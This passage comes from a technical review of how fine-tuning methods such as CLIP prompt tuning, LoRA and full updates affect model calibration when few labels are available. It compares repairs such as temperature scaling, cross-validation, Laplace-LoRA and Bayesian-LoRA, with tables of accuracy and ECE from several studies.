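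Both papers report overconfidence on unseen classes and underconfidence on trained ones. The underconfidence is surprising after the earlier argument that small samples make models too sure of themselves. Ahamed and colleagues explain it with geometry. CLIP represents the image and each class description as vectors of length one, and a class's logit is their dot product times a constant $\tau$. If the vectors of classes $j$ and $k$ are at an angle $\theta$, the probabilities obey

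$$\left|\log\frac{p_j}{p_k}\right| \le 2\tau \sin\frac{\theta}{2}.$$

With $\tau = 100$ and an angle of one degree, the right-hand side is 1.75, so the model can't be more than 85% confident in one class over the other. Training can limit confidence by pushing the class vectors together. This may be part of the answer, but an image vector reaches the limit only if it lies exactly along the difference between the two class vectors. Across datasets, Ahamed and colleagues also found only a weak relationship between these angles and calibration on trained classes.

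The pattern doesn't seem to hold everywhere. On the trained aircraft classes, CoOp had an accuracy of 35.2% and an ECE of 25.7%. If the calibration error came entirely from underconfidence, the average confidence would be below 10%, so overconfidence is more likely.

Calibration worsens on unseen classes because training changes the text that goes in front of their names, and there are no labelled images of those classes to correct the result. More labels for the trained classes don't help. When Ahamed and colleagues increased the sample from 4 to 32 images per class, the standard methods became better calibrated on trained classes but worse on unseen ones.

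Prompt tuning can also improve calibration when the style of the images changes. Across five variants of ImageNet, MaPLe lowered ECE from 3.9% to 3.0% on trained classes and from 4.0% to 2.9% on unseen ones. Unadapted CLIP has the same accuracy, 60.52%, for both groups of classes, which suggests that its figures cover all the classes together and so aren't directly comparable with MaPLe's.

### More passes through the same examples

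Training for longer on the same examples can make calibration much worse while barely improving accuracy. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* shows this most clearly. Its model, Laya, reads a message and picks one of several named options, such as the department that should handle a support ticket. Training updates all 395 million weights. A language model wrote every message and label, and the test set has 1,065 further messages from the same source.

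The standard recipe makes four passes through the data, so a small training set gets far fewer gradient steps than a large one. The experiment also included runs on the small sets with as many steps as the full set gets.

| Labelled rows | Passes | Gradient steps | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 143 | 4 | 12 | 74.3% | 6.7% |
| 143 | 54 | 162 | 76.2% | 20.6% |
| 564 | 4 | 32 | 78.7% | 5.3% |
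| 564 | 20 | 160 | 80.6% | 13.1% |
| 2,818 | 4 | 160 | 86.9% | 7.0% |

With 143 rows, the extra passes tripled the ECE. Accuracy rose by 1.9 points, which could easily be due to chance. The final ECE of 20.6% is close to the test error of 23.8%, as expected when a model's confidence is close to 100% on nearly every prediction.

The table also helps explain why more data doesn't always appear to improve calibration. With four passes over each dataset, ECE has no clear trend: it was 6.7% with 143 rows, 9.6% with 281, 4.1% with 564 (averaged over two runs) and 7.0% with all 2,818. The smaller datasets have fewer examples to learn from, but four passes over them also take fewer training steps. When each run has about 160 steps, ECE falls steadily as the number of rows grows, from 20.6% to 13.1% to 7.0%.

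Each setting in this comparison had one run, except the full set, which had four. Two ordinary runs on 564 rows differed by more than two points of ECE, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the increases of 8 and 14 points are much larger than that difference. ECE rose even though the trainer already corrects the model's probabilities with temperatures fitted on a tenth of the rows, which is 14 examples for the smallest set.

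Wrong labels pushed the error the other way. The same experiment replaced some of the labels in the full training set with random wrong ones:

| Wrong labels | Accuracy | Average confidence minus accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | +6.6 points | 7.0% |
| 10% | 86.7% | −4.6 points | 6.4% |
| 20% | 83.5% | −12.3 points | 13.1% |
| 40% | 78.1% | −24.3 points | 24.4% |

With 10% wrong labels, the ECE is slightly better than with clean labels, but the model is underconfident instead of overconfident. A hospital that looked only at ECE would miss this change. The wrong labels can lower confidence by making the training examples harder to fit and by corrupting the rows on which the trainer fits its temperatures. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

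Language models that write free text need a different measure, because a translation can be partly right. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) uses the prediction-rejection ratio. One discards answers in order of confidence, starting with the least confident, and follows the average quality of the answers that remain. If $A$ is the area under that curve,

$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{confidence}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{perfect}} - A_{\text{random}}}.$$

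A PRR of 1 means that confidence ranks the answers perfectly by quality, and 0 means that it ranks them no better than chance. PRR depends only on this ranking, so a model that is 20 points too confident in every answer can still have a PRR of 1. These results are therefore weak evidence of whether answers given 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time.

The study trained six language models on translation, question answering and school mathematics, and calculated 12 confidence scores for each. Of the 216 combinations of model, task and score, 112 got worse after training and 104 got better. The paper concludes that the effect is unpredictable, but the nearly even split is probably an artefact. Several of the scores, such as entropy, are high when the model is uncertain, and the paper appears to rank answers by them without reversing the order. For BART, one of the smaller models, PRR on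 question answering changed by +0.626 with average token probability and by −0.638 with average token entropy. Those two scores normally carry nearly the same information with opposite signs, so the second change appears to be an improvement reported with the wrong sign.

Average token probability doesn't have this problem. By that score, training improved the ranking in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task and worsened it in five, four of which were in mathematics. Training therefore usually made confidence a better way to separate good answers from bad ones, and the exceptions depended more on the task than on chance.

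The amount of training still mattered. PRR fell by as much as 0.29 from one pass through the data to the next. Training on 100, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 examples gave significantly different results in 31 of the 216 combinations. That number dropped to 13 when every run had 2,500 gradient steps, so part of the apparent effect of sample size came from the number of steps, as it did in the decision encoder.

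After the first pass, further training of Llama 3.1 8B on question answering raised its confidence but lowered the quality of its answers on 51% of the test questions, while on 12% it lowered confidence and raised quality. In the other five models, confidence and quality moved in the same direction on 63% to 85% of the questions. On question answering and mathematics, confidence also tended to be slightly higher for answers that resembled the training data, whether or not they were correct.

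### Do fewer trainable parameters protect calibration?

Training fewer parameters doesn't reliably protect calibration, and in these experiments the training objective mattered more. CoOp changes almost nothing in CLIP, but it damaged calibration on unseen classes more than the other methods did. KgCoOp also trains only text prompts, but its penalty for moving away from the original class descriptions kept ECE on unseen classes below that of unadapted CLIP. MaPLe trains more parameters than CoOp and was better calibrated on both seen and unseen classes.

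Trojan and Gebala compared LoRA with full updates on RoBERTa, using standard language tasks. The figures after ± are the spread between runs.

| Task | Training examples | ECE, full update | ECE, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment (RTE) | 2,500 | 10.4 ± 4.5% | 12.4 ± 0.7% |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 3,700 | 11.1 ± 2.3% | 8.8 ± 1.2% |
| Grammar (CoLA) | 8,500 | 13.6 ± 0.8% | 12.0 ± 2.5% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 67,000 | 3.5 ± 1.7% | 4.6 ± 0.1% |
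| Answer in the text (QNLI) | 105,000 | 7.2 ± 0.2% | 3.6 ± 1.1% |

LoRA had the lower ECE on three of these five tasks, but the difference is clearly larger than the spread between runs only on QNLI. The three smallest training sets had the highest ECEs under both methods. The tasks also differ in difficulty, so size may not be the cause.

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2024) reached a similar result with larger models in *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models*. They trained two language models of 7 billion parameters to detect hate speech, and two image models to classify faces by gender and age. LoRA and full updates had comparable ECEs, and neither was consistently better, even in the groups of people for whom calibration was worst. LoRA's probabilities were more often near 0 or 1, which Ding and colleagues take as a sign of overconfidence. But such probabilities can be well calibrated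 if the predictions are right often enough, and the similar ECEs suggest that they mostly were.

The smallest hate-speech dataset had about 6,000 examples, and the smallest training set in the RoBERTa comparison had 2,500. A target sample of 50 or 200 examples is much easier to overfit, so the near parity seen with thousands of examples may not hold. The Winogrande experiment was closer to that size, with 580 examples, and LoRA became severely overconfident, but the experiment did not include a full update for comparison.

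In one experiment, the full update was far better calibrated than LoRA. *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained RoBERTa to judge whether one sentence follows from another. ECE was 1.8% after a full update, 14.9% with LoRA at rank 16 and 15.2% at rank 4. Average confidence was 96% after the full update, and 80% and 76% with LoRA. The gap in ECE was widest on sentences whose annotators had disagreed, at 28.9% with rank 4 and 4.5% with the full update. The paper attributes this to LoRA's limited capacity, which is plausible because a model that can't fit the task well may have poor probabilities without ever becoming overconfident. Each method was run only once, but a 13-point difference is large enough to take seriously.

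Restricting LoRA further has had mixed effects. Trojan and Gebala used a small second network to generate LoRA's two matrices, then tried fixing one matrix at random values and generating only the other. When the second network was a transformer, fixing the matrix lowered ECE on film reviews from 4.0% to 2.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. On the grammar task, ECE fell from 11.9% to 10.0%, and the task score, a correlation multiplied by 100, fell from 64.4 to 60.7. When the second network was a simpler design, fixing the matrix worsened both calibration and the task score on both tasks. On the grammar task, ECE rose from 11.6% to 13.0% and the score fell from 63.5 to 48.3.

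Longer training worsened calibration in every configuration that Trojan and Gebala tracked, including ordinary LoRA, even while task scores were improving. In *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* (2026), limiting how far LoRA's added weights could move, using a penalty that pulled them towards zero, improved calibration but lowered accuracy on the smallest training sets.

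## How can calibration be repaired when labels are scarce?

Labels used for training can't give a fair check of the model's confidence, so a hospital with 50 labelled images must decide how many to hold back. Training on more images should make the model more accurate, but it leaves fewer for checking how far to trust the model's probabilities. If the hospital uses all 50 for both and the updated model classifies every one correctly, the measured accuracy will be 100%, and any correction fitted on those images will raise the model's confidence further.

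A hospital with few labelled images can hold some back for calibration, use cross-validation so that every image is used for both training and calibration, or reuse the calibration correction from the source model. All three options can use temperature scaling.

### Fitting a temperature

Guo and colleagues describe temperature scaling as a separate stage after training:

1. Freeze the model's weights.
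2. Calculate the logits for labelled examples that the model didn't train on.
3. Find the number $T$ that gives the lowest NLL on these examples when it divides all the logits.
4. Divide the logits of every later input by $T$ before applying softmax.

In the earlier worked example, the overtrained model had a margin of 4, but a margin of 1.386 would match its 80% accuracy, so the best temperature is $4/1.386 = 2.89$. Dividing the logits by this temperature lowers the test NLL from 0.818 to 0.500. The temperature is easy to find because the NLL is a convex function of $1/T$, so any local minimum is also the global minimum. Guo and colleagues' solver needed about ten iterations.

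Temperature scaling suits small samples because it fits a single parameter, which leaves little room to overfit. Guo and colleagues compared it with matrix scaling, which multiplies the logits by a full matrix and adds an offset to each class. For 200 species of birds, matrix scaling has to fit 40,200 parameters on 2,897 images. It raised ECE from 9.2% to 21.1%, while temperature scaling lowered it to 1.9%. With ten classes and 5,000 images, the two methods did about equally well.

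A single temperature makes all predictions less confident or all of them more confident, so it can't correct a model that is overconfident about tumours and underconfident about healthy images, as can happen after training on a balanced sample. With prompts like CoOp's, CLIP was often underconfident on trained classes and overconfident on unseen ones, so a temperature fitted on the trained classes could make calibration worse on the unseen ones.

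### Holding labels back

The temperature is a single number, but estimating it well still takes enough examples. In the worked example, the fitted temperature sets the model's confidence equal to its accuracy on the held-out images. With ten images, nine correct answers give a temperature of 1.82 and a confidence of 90%, while seven give 4.72 and 70%. On average, the corrected confidence is about 10 points from the true accuracy, compared with 18 points before the correction.

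There is also an 11% chance that the model gets all ten images right. The NLL then keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, so the fit pushes confidence towards 100%. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, describe this problem and suggest two remedies. One is to forbid temperatures below 1, so the correction cannot raise confidence. The other is to smooth the fit slightly. For example, adding one imaginary correct answer and one imaginary error would turn ten out of ten into eleven out of twelve, giving a confidence of 92%.

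Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) provide evidence on larger samples in *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*. They trained Llama 2 7B with LoRA on six sets of questions, first with all the labels and then with a fifth held back. Holding labels back lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 points, and accuracy was slightly higher on two of the sets, though the two experiments also stopped training at different points. On the smallest set, a version of Winogrande with 640 examples, fitting a temperature on the 128 held-back examples cut ECE from 30.8% to 12.8%.

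Part of the remaining error may arise because Yang and colleagues used the same 128 examples to fit the temperature and to choose which saved version of the model to keep. This choice tends to favour a version that did well on those examples by luck. Its accuracy is then higher on them than on new examples, so the fitted temperature is too low.

### Using every label twice

Cross-validation avoids giving up any training data. With 50 images and five parts, the procedure is:

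1. Train five copies of the source model, each on 40 images, leaving out a different ten each time.
2. Have each copy predict the ten images it didn't train on.
3. Pool the 50 predictions and fit one temperature on them.
4. Train a final model on all 50 images and divide its logits by that temperature.

scikit-learn's *CalibratedClassifierCV*, a tool in a widely used machine-learning library, offers this procedure and supports temperature scaling. The five extra training runs together process as much data as four full updates.

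The library can also fit a separate correction for each copy and average the five corrected models, as scikit-learn's *Probability calibration* guide explains. This is riskier with a small sample, because the fitted temperature falls to zero when a copy's predictions contain no errors. If each copy is right 80% of the time, there is about a 43% chance that at least one of the five sets of ten predictions contains no errors. With all 50 predictions pooled, this almost never happens.

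The pooled temperature comes from the five copies, but the final model trains on a quarter more images than each copy did. It is therefore probably a little more accurate, and its logits may be further apart if it also takes more steps. Keeping the number of steps the same should limit the mismatch. With only one image per class, each copy's held-out images belong to classes it has never trained on, so it will do badly on them and the temperature will be too high.

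### Borrowing a temperature from the source model

A source model often comes with a temperature fitted on thousands of labelled examples from its original distribution. Reusing this temperature requires no target labels, but Guo and colleagues' method assumes that the training, validation and test data come from the same distribution.

Suppose the source model has a logit margin of 4 and is right 95% of the time at its original hospital. A temperature of 1.36 is best for that hospital because it lowers the model's confidence to 95%. If a new scanner reduces accuracy to 80% and the margins stay the same, the model will still be 95% confident. It now needs a temperature of 2.89, which can't be estimated from the old data. Updating the model adds a second problem, because it changes the logits that the old temperature was meant to correct.

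### Recalibrating without an update

The hospital can avoid this dilemma by leaving the weights unchanged. The source model hasn't trained on any of the 50 images, so the hospital can use all of them to fit a temperature. This takes almost no computation and can't cause forgetting, but it also can't correct any wrong answers.

Suppose the source model is right on 60% of the new images. With a suitable temperature, its NLL in the two-class example is 0.673. An updated model with 80% accuracy and a margin of 4 makes half as many errors, but its NLL is worse, at 0.818. Setting the updated model's temperature to 2.89 lowers its NLL to 0.500. Recalibrating the source model can therefore be better than updating it without recalibration, especially for a doctor who acts on the probabilities. Recalibration alone is much less attractive when an update would fix many errors and enough labels remain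 to calibrate the updated model.

Hedna and colleagues asked language models to state a confidence with each answer, then used test-time training without labels to improve those stated confidences. Recalibrating the confidences by scaling them, using labels and five-fold cross-validation, gave a lower ECE than the test-time training did. But it also squeezed them into a narrow range, from 44% to 56% for one Llama model.

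Hedna and colleagues treat this narrow range as a drawback of scaling, but it may accurately reflect how weakly the model's confidence was related to correctness. For their three-billion-parameter Llama, a correct answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one only 51% of the time, barely better than chance. When confidence is this uninformative, a calibrated model has to give nearly the same probability to every answer.

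### Averaging over plausible weights

A small sample leaves many of a model's weights uncertain, since different values would fit the labels about equally well. Averaging the predictions of several plausible versions of the model lowers confidence where they disagree. If three versions give margins of 7, 4 and 1, the average probability is 90%, although a margin of 4 alone would give 98%. If the margins are 4.5, 4 and 3.5, the average is 98%. Unlike a single temperature, this correction can differ from one input to the next.

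Yang and colleagues' method, Laplace-LoRA, starts from a model that has already gone through ordinary LoRA training. It measures how sharply the loss curves around the trained LoRA weights and treats the plausible weights as a normal distribution with covariance

$$\Sigma = (F + \lambda I)^{-1}.$$

Here $F$ is an estimate of the curvature. Where the labels provide little information about a weight, $F$ is small and the uncertainty is large. The constant $\lambda$ limits that uncertainty and can be chosen from the training data alone. For a new input, the logits follow a normal distribution centred on the trained model's logits, with covariance $J^\top \Sigma J$, where $J$ holds the gradients of the logits with respect to the weights. The final prediction averages the softmax probabilities over random draws from this distribution.

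Laplace-LoRA applies the Laplace approximation only to LoRA's roughly six million weights, which makes it feasible for a model with seven billion. The full covariance matrix for those weights would still be too large, so the method uses a compressed approximation. With all 640 Winogrande labels used for training and none held out for validation, it cut ECE from 31.2% to 2.1% and barely changed accuracy.

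Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA Ensembles for Large Language Model Fine-Tuning*, train five sets of LoRA weights on the same examples, varying the random starting values and the order of the examples, and average the five predictions. For a model with 13 billion parameters, each set takes up 30 megabytes, compared with 25 gigabytes for the model itself. Their six training sets ranged from 397 to 8,741 questions.

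| Training questions | Subject | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 397 | Social sciences | 60% | 28% | 2.72 |
| 411 | Science and mathematics | 41% | 40% | 4.04 |
| 1,119 | School science, hard | 69% | 19% | 1.46 |
| 2,249 | School science, easy | 86% | 9% | 0.92 |
| 4,957 | Elementary science | 85% | 7% | 0.58 |
| 8,741 | Common sense | 83% | 6% | 0.58 |

The ensemble usually improved on a single model, but it was still severely overconfident on the smallest sets. Assigning 25% to each of four options would give an NLL of 1.39, much better than the ensemble's 2.72 and 4.04. Averaging the five versions' predictions can't help when all five are confident in the same wrong answer.

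Very strong weight decay on LoRA's $B$ matrix stopped the NLL from growing this large. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph set the decay between 100 and 1,000, compared with the usual 0.01. Decay this strong pulls the model back towards its source weights. It usually lowered accuracy, but combining it with the ensemble consistently gave the best NLL.

*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) builds uncertainty into training. It replaces LoRA's fixed matrices $A$ and $B$ with random ones, each controlled by a small random 9 × 9 matrix $U$. Each training step draws values for the small matrices, expands them into $A$ and $B$, adds noise and calculates the loss. The loss penalizes moving the distribution of $U$ away from its starting assumption, which discourages the model from becoming certain without good evidence. At prediction time, the method draws four versions of the weights and averages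 their probabilities.

The next table compares the remaining ECE on six tasks. Each method could use a held-back part of the labels.

| Task | Labels (about) | LoRA alone | Temperature | Laplace-LoRA | Bayesian-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande, small | 640 | 30.8% | 12.8% | 7.8% | 4.9% |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,120 | 26.1% | 4.6% | 7.5% | 9.2% |
| ARC-Easy | 2,250 | 8.9% | 4.7% | 3.4% | 5.3% |
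| Winogrande, medium | 2,560 | 24.9% | 6.3% | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| OpenBookQA | 4,960 | 9.8% | 7.2% | 3.5% | 5.7% |
| BoolQ | 9,430 | 7.4% | 2.5% | 1.9% | 2.1% |
| Average | | 18.0% | 6.4% | 4.8% | 5.0% |

Scaling with a single temperature removed about two-thirds of the average calibration error, and the more elaborate methods added little. Bayesian-LoRA's reported reduction of up to 84% comes from the first row of the table. On that task its NLL was 0.79, worse than the 0.69 of a model that gives both options 50%, while temperature scaling reached 0.68. A model with a low ECE can therefore still assign very low probability to some correct answers.

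Bayesian-LoRA was more accurate than ordinary LoRA on all six tasks, by up to four points. But Lin and colleagues also trained it with label smoothing, which sets the target probability for the correct answer slightly below 100% and so limits overconfidence by itself. Most of their baseline figures match Yang and colleagues' exactly, so the baselines may not have used label smoothing.

Temperature scaling worked less well on longer answers. In Lin and colleagues' test on competition mathematics, it lowered the ECE of a 14-billion-parameter model only from 12.2% to 10.7%. The ECE was 7.1% with Laplace-LoRA and 5.8% with Bayesian-LoRA.

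### Repairs without labels

If the source model is already well calibrated on the new data, its confidence can serve as a guide for the adapted model. *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (Liang, Liang et al., 2026) applies this idea to CLIP after test-time prompt tuning, which adapts the prompt to each image separately, without labels. Its method, CoTS, selects the altered copies of the image on which the adapted model is most confident, then finds the temperature that brings the adapted model's confidence on those copies closest to the source model's. E-CoTS also averages the predictions for the original image and the selected copies.

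| Four variants of ImageNet | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 57.2% | 5.0% |
| Prompt tuning | 60.7% | 11.9% |
| With CoTS | 60.7% | 5.3% |
| With E-CoTS | 63.0% | 5.4% |

CoTS removed nearly all the extra calibration error without affecting accuracy, but it inherits the source model's mistakes. On the deliberately hard photographs of ImageNet-A, a smaller version of CLIP started with an ECE of 21.2%. Prompt tuning raised this to 31.0%, and CoTS brought it down only to 17.5%.

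The method also relies on the update changing accuracy very little, but a labelled update may change it a lot. In an earlier example, an update raised accuracy from 60% to 80% and average confidence from 73% to 85%. Bringing confidence back to 73% would replace 5 points of overconfidence with 7 points of underconfidence.

Hedna and colleagues' method, SECL, uses test-time training to improve calibration itself. It applies to the confidence that a language model states with its answer, and works as follows:

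1. The model answers a question and states its confidence as a digit from 0 to 9, which stands for a range of ten percentage points.
2. A frozen copy of the original model estimates the probability that the answer is true, and does the same for several alternative answers.
3. Comparing these estimates gives a second measure of confidence.
4. If the two measures differ by more than one range, a small LoRA update moves the stated confidence towards the second measure.

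To set the target for each update, the method caps the difference between the model's stated confidence and the second measure at 15 percentage points, then moves the stated confidence toward the second measure by half of that capped difference. If the stated confidence is 90% and the second measure is 30%, the target is 82.5%. The method trains on 50 questions at a time, and only after a change in the entropy of the model's output suggests that the type of question has changed.

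Hedna and colleagues tested SECL on 2,000 questions, in blocks of arithmetic, general knowledge, science and common misconceptions. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 17.0% to 5.0% for the smaller of two Llama models and from 25.1% to 11.0% for Phi, which had the smallest relative improvement. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. The improvement depended heavily on the order of the blocks. Across the four models, ECE fell by 56–78% in the original order but by only 16–60% in reverse.

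Better calibration didn't always make confidence more informative. After the updates, Phi gave a correct answer a higher confidence than a wrong one only 52% of the time, down from 60%. SECL also needs the second measure to be better than the stated confidence, and for one Qwen model it wasn't. When Hedna and colleagues replaced it with the share of repeated answers that agreed, ECE rose to 43.2%, compared with 17.0% before any training. A site without labels couldn't detect such a failure. Labels may also have influenced the method indirectly, since Hedna and colleagues chose one setting for each model in preliminary runs.

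### Cost, and calibration after a further shift

A model whose calibration has been repaired can lose it when the data change again. Yang and colleagues checked this by training on OpenBookQA's elementary science questions and then testing on questions about computer science, engineering, law and health. Lin and colleagues repeated the test with more methods. The last column of the table gives the average ECE over those four subjects for each method included in these tests.

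| Method | Labels for the repair | Extra compute | ECE after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA alone | None | None | 35.5% |
| Temperature, held-back slice | A fifth of the sample in these tests | Under a second | 18.2% |
| Temperature, five-fold cross-validation | None beyond the training sample | About four more updates | Not tested |
| LoRA ensemble | None beyond the training sample | One training run and one prediction per member | 31.5% with three members |
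| Laplace-LoRA | None required | Training 2–14% longer, predictions about 4.4 times the cost | 17.2% |
| Bayesian-LoRA | Some, to decide when to stop | Training 1.23 times the cost, predictions 2.8 times | 15.2% |
| CoTS | None | About 25% more time per image | Different test: 5.3% on ImageNet variants |
| SECL | None | 1.8 to 4.6 times the cost per question | Different test: 16–78% lower than before |

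None of the methods in the science test kept its calibration. After temperature scaling, the ECE was 7.2% on OpenBookQA and 18.2% on the new subjects. Temperature scaling still came close to Laplace-LoRA. The one-point difference between them in the table means little, because the temperature-scaling results varied by about five points between runs. The comparison with uncorrected LoRA is less exact, because that figure comes from a model whose training stopped at a different point.

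Bayesian-LoRA had the lowest average, but Laplace-LoRA did much better on engineering, at 12.8% against 20.4%. Both need more computation for every prediction, which may matter more than training time at a site that trains on 50 images and then classifies thousands. A temperature adds almost no computation to a prediction, and the site can refit it on a few dozen new labels without retraining the model.

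## Does updating all weights give better accuracy than updating a few?

With a few thousand labelled examples and a well-chosen learning rate for each method, LoRA and a full update perform almost equally well. With fewer than 1,000 examples, the limited evidence slightly favours LoRA. Accuracy often depends more on which layers are updated than on how many.

The argument for updating all weights is that it can make any change the network is capable of. LoRA's changes are limited by its rank, and updating only the last layer can only recombine existing features. If a new microscope requires a change outside those limits, more labels won't enable either method to make it.

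The number of trainable weights is a poor guide to the risk of overfitting 50 images, although the argument for updating only a few weights is that it lowers this risk. In Luo, Zhang and colleagues' few-shot tests, LoRA moved the weights further than the full update did and was still slightly more accurate.

### How much a small update can hold

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that LoRA performs as well as updating all the weights when it is applied to every layer and has enough trainable parameters to hold the information in the training data.

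By a rough calculation, a small target dataset contains too little information to fill even the smallest LoRA adapter, the set of weights that LoRA adds to a model. Earlier research found that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter. A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters, so it can store about 6 million bits. A language model's total loss on its first pass through a dataset is an upper bound on the bits needed to memorise it, and the loss is usually around 1 bit per token. A hundred examples with 500-token answers would therefore need at most about 50,000 bits. The labels for 50 images, each showing one of six cell types, contain at most about 129 bits.

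Thinking Machines also tested whether a low-rank change generalises well, since having enough capacity for the data doesn't guarantee that it will. Its researchers trained Llama and Qwen models with ranks from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate in each case. At high ranks, LoRA's loss fell along nearly the same curve as a full update's. At low ranks, it followed that curve at first and then fell more slowly, and the slowdown came sooner at smaller ranks. For a model with one billion parameters, high-rank LoRA did better than the full update on one dataset and worse on the other. The experiments measured loss instead of accuracy, and the main ones used far more data than a target sample contains.

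The choice of layers for LoRA matters even with little data. A language model has attention layers, which pass information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process each token separately and hold most of the weights. LoRA on the attention layers alone, with 250 million trainable parameters, did clearly worse than LoRA on the MLP layers alone, with 240 million.

The theory of short updates, in which one example's effect on another prediction depends on $K$, the dot product of their gradients, suggests why. LoRA's matrix $B$ starts at zero, so at first LoRA uses each weight gradient $G$ only after multiplying it by the random matrix $A$. Random matrices roughly preserve dot products, up to a constant:

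$$\langle G_i A^\top,\, G_j A^\top\rangle \approx c\,\langle G_i, G_j\rangle.$$

LoRA on every layer therefore begins by learning almost the same thing as a full update. Skipping the MLP layers removes most of the terms that make up $K$.

### A tiny model that needed a full update

McGovern (2025), in *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models*, found a case in which only full updates worked. The network has 7 million parameters and applies the same layers repeatedly to refine its answer to an ARC puzzle. It receives the puzzle along with a task embedding, a vector of 512 trainable numbers that represents the puzzle's rule. Each puzzle and each rotated, flipped or recoloured copy has its own embedding, and the embeddings for new puzzles start untrained.

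McGovern took a network trained on the original ARC puzzles and updated it on the example pairs of 120 harder puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Over the first 6,000 steps, updating all the weights gave the best accuracy, whether from the start or after a period of training only the embeddings. LoRA combined with embedding training gave low accuracy, and training the embeddings alone solved almost none of the puzzles.

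McGovern then entered the 2025 ARC Prize contest with a network pretrained on ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. He updated only the embeddings for the first quarter of the steps and all the weights for the rest. The entry scored 6.67%. Resubmissions of the same pretrained network with minor changes scored between 3.33% and 6.67%, which would be between four and eight puzzles solved on a set of 120. McGovern didn't enter a LoRA version, so the contest score shows that a full update can work, but not whether LoRA would have done worse.

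The comparison before the contest is also noisy. LoRA looked worse than training the embeddings alone when the network had two attempts at each answer, but slightly better when it had 1,000. The network had also seen six of the 120 puzzles before.

A more serious problem is that every method used the same hyperparameters, taken from the original training with minor changes. The learning rate for the network's main weights was 0.0002. LoRA usually needs a rate at least ten times higher than a full update does, so it may have learned too slowly. McGovern also trained one set of LoRA weights for all the puzzles. In Akyürek and colleagues' experiments, a shared set worked less well than a separate set for each puzzle.

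The learning rate is a less likely explanation for the embeddings' failure, because they had their own rate of 0.02. They also had plenty of trainable parameters, about 61 million across 120 puzzles with about 1,000 versions each, which is far more than the rest of the network has. McGovern suggests that an embedding can only select and combine operations the network has already learned, so a puzzle that needs a new operation requires changing the network itself.

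*Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks* (Deliège, Beger and colleagues, 2026) had more success training only the embedding. It used the 18-million-parameter network from *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* and the original ARC puzzles, which are easier than McGovern's. Training just the embedding, less than 0.01% of the parameters, solved 17% of the test puzzles. The researchers also created puzzles that move a single coloured cell by a set distance. With only the embedding trained, the network could handle new combinations of moves that lay between those it had practised, but not moves outside that range. This fits McGovern's explanation.

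*Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, 2026) reports that the original version of that network, which updates all its weights, solves 54.5% of the test puzzles. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck varied the length of the update for this vision network and for McGovern's type of recursive network, retraining both separately for each puzzle. Showing the networks about 20 times as many training pairs raised the score in all 20 comparisons, by a median of 6.1 points for the vision network and 5.4 for the recursive one. Each setting was run only once, but such consistent gains are unlikely to be chance. A ranking of update methods after 6,000 steps could therefore change with longer training, especially if one method had too low a learning rate.

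### The learning rate can decide the result

The most thorough comparison at each method's best learning rate is *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), by O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge at Baseten, a company that sells model services. They trained nine language models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on four customers' datasets, with two batch sizes. In all 72 combinations, updating all weights gave an equal or lower loss on held-out examples than updating a few.

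The differences were small, however. LoRA achieved a median of 98% of the full update's improvement. If a full update lowered the loss from 1.50 to 1.00, for example, LoRA would lower it to 1.01. The search for good settings didn't favour the full update, since it tried five learning rates for LoRA and four for the full update.

A full update can also make changes of much higher rank, but the higher rank hardly helped. O'Neill and colleagues cite Biderman and colleagues (2024), who found that full updates had 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter. In O'Neill and colleagues' own tests, raising LoRA's rank above 64 brought no benefit, and halving it to 32 increased the loss by at most 0.003.

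The best learning rate was about 0.001 for LoRA and 0.00003 for the full update, so comparing them at one shared rate would be misleading. At 0.00003 LoRA would barely have started to learn, and at 0.001 the full update would run at about 33 times its best rate. Even a smaller error in the rate can matter. O'Neill and colleagues first ran the full update of an 80-billion-parameter model at 0.0001, and its loss came within 0.003 of LoRA's only after they lowered the rate to 0.00004.

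Thinking Machines found that LoRA's best learning rate was only about 10 times that of full fine-tuning, or about 15 times in runs of fewer than 100 steps. LoRA needs a higher rate in short runs because $B$ starts at zero, and until it grows, changes to $A$ have almost no effect on the output. O'Neill and colleagues' ratio of 33 is coarse because they tried rates roughly a factor of three apart, so the two results are closer than they look.

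Each run in the Baseten study made one pass through 5,000 examples. Overfitting is much more likely with a target sample of only 50, which training usually repeats many times. A lower loss also doesn't always mean better answers. For a given model, dataset and training method, the correlation between loss and answer quality ranged from −0.38 to −0.88, so a 2% difference in improvement may make no practical difference.

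The learning rate also determined the outcome in a comparison that measured accuracy. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a 400-million-parameter language model to judge whether a user's prompt is safe. One was an encoder, which reads the whole prompt at once and classifies it, and the other was a decoder, which reads from left to right and can also write its verdict. They trained on about 29,000 prompts, ran most settings with 15 random seeds, and averaged accuracy over the two classes.

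| Model and output | Learning rates | LoRA | Full update | Full minus LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, class scores | Preset | 82.6% | 84.6% | +2.06 points |
| Decoder, class scores | Preset | 78.0% | 80.8% | +2.75 points |
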